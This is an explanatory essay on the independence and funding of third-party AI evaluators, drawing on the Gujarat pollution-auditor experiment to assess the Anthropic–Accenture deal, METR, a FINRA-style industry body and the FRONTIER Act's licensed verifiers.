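Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples properly, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings.

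In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned half of 473 plants to the new rules for two years. Those plants had to accept an auditor picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate its readings had been.

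Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new rules, at about 6% of audits. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

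The plants with the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. They might have ignored it if the regulator had been unwilling to punish them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they found some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The changes could also support each other. An auditor with a 20% chance of a repeat visit will be honest only if the penalty for getting caught is more than five times what it gains by lying. At those odds, if an evaluator would lose a $10 million contract by criticising a developer, the penalty for a false report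 would have to exceed $50 million. When someone else assigns and pays the evaluator, it has much less to gain by lying, so a far smaller penalty is enough.

### Who pays AI's evaluators

AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as the plants did under the old system. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that it had picked Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that independent evaluation had no settled funding system. Anthropic chose to pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

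More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the same day about what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that frontier companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture seems to fail the condition on commercial business, since it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Any Accenture evaluator who harshly criticised Claude would be criticising a product their colleagues help sell.

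The letter's conditions allow direct payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings. But the Gujarat auditors had a reason to report good results even without a contract that rewarded them, because they knew a plant could hire someone else the next year. Accenture's agreement isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, although it might still want a reputation among developers for being easy to work with.

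METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on developers for access. Tom's Guide reports that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The Indian Express describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

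Donations also may not be large enough. Anthropic's planned share of the Accenture investment averages at least $200 million a year, nearly 12 times the $17 million that METR received from the Audacious Project in 2024. A common pool could pay for work on that larger scale without making an evaluator depend on one developer.

Developers could copy much of the Gujarat system. They would pay into a fund, and a neutral administrator would assign an evaluator to each model and have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests. Repeat tests should be easier in AI than in Gujarat, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a developer can save an exact copy of a model for the second evaluator to test. Judgements about how a company makes decisions are harder to repeat.

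Random assignment would be harder because evaluators are few and specialised. An administrator can't send experts on biological weapons to look for signs of deception. It might have only two or three qualified candidates for a job, and a new team would need time to learn a developer's systems. Developers would also have to admit evaluators they hadn't chosen, and many would probably object to that more than to the cost.

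### The charge of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's largest companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had something like this in mind when he accused the big American developers of forming a cartel. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains how it could work. A company that helps decide when a model is too dangerous to release has some influence over whether and when a rival can release its own.

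AI Central overstates how much the developers have already agreed on. It describes common thresholds for releasing models, but each company still sets its own. The paper's argument fits the planned standards authority better, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would found it together.

Rules can burden newcomers even if nobody intends them to. Suppose every new model needs a $20 million audit. Each audit would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual sales 0.04% of those sales, and a start-up with $50 million in annual sales 40%. The large developer may sincerely believe that every model needs the audit, but it would still benefit from the rule.

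Supporters of an industry body reply that someone has to pay for the testing and that developers have the money. According to The Straits Times, Demis Hassabis wrote that funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract skilled staff and pay for computing power. This is a good reason for the largest companies to fund the body, but not to control it. Even Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who welcomed embedded evaluators, cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

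### What the brokers' regulator adds

Hassabis modelled his proposed body on FINRA, which has several protections that a voluntary club lacks. The law generally requires American brokers who deal with the public to join, so a careless one can't avoid inspection by staying out. FINRA can fine or expel members. Its board has more public members than industry ones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes to its rules. Members can appeal penalties to the SEC, and then to a court.

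The SEC's oversight answers much of the charge that large brokers control FINRA, because they can't simply write a rule against small brokers and enforce it. The oversight also limits FINRA's power to punish members. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

The AI version would lack these protections at first. Hassabis wanted companies to submit models voluntarily to begin with, so a careless developer could choose not to take part. The authority that the three companies have since discussed would be independent of the government, so a start-up might have to take a complaint to a board its competitors had set up. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, which makes it hard for any three to dominate it. An AI body might have six members, and would need outsiders with real voting power from the start.

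### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would put the government in charge of licensing evaluators. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size:

| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum, but must train a model with very large computing power | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
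| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company followed its own safety framework. The licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework was good enough, including for models the company used only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold an unfavorable one.

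To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the changes it recommended. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk.

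Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods because the law wouldn't require a single way of testing. The size thresholds also partly address the objection about capture, since a start-up wouldn't need a licensed verifier.

Critics worry about a shortage of verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article by amuse, compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A growing developer that crossed the $5 billion threshold could find that its rivals had already hired every good verifier. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to review the market for verifiers every year. But these reviews wouldn't increase the number of experts, and strict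 independence rules would shrink the supply further.

The bill also wouldn't solve the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, because each developer would still hire its own verifier. If several verifiers had licences, a developer could pick the most lenient. The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might go years before one exposed it. The exception for problems a verifier had identified could also encourage it to recommend dozens of minor changes to protect itself. Repeat tests by a second verifier would catch bad work much sooner. Congress could also have the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from fees on developers.

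Exempting smaller companies could also leave dangerous models unchecked. A developer that cheaply copied a stronger model might never spend $10 billion on AI, and so would never need a licensed verifier. Basing the requirement on what a model can do would cover that developer, but would also bring back the burden on start-ups.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. Developers would then no longer choose their verifier, but the government would have to compete with them for the same few experts.
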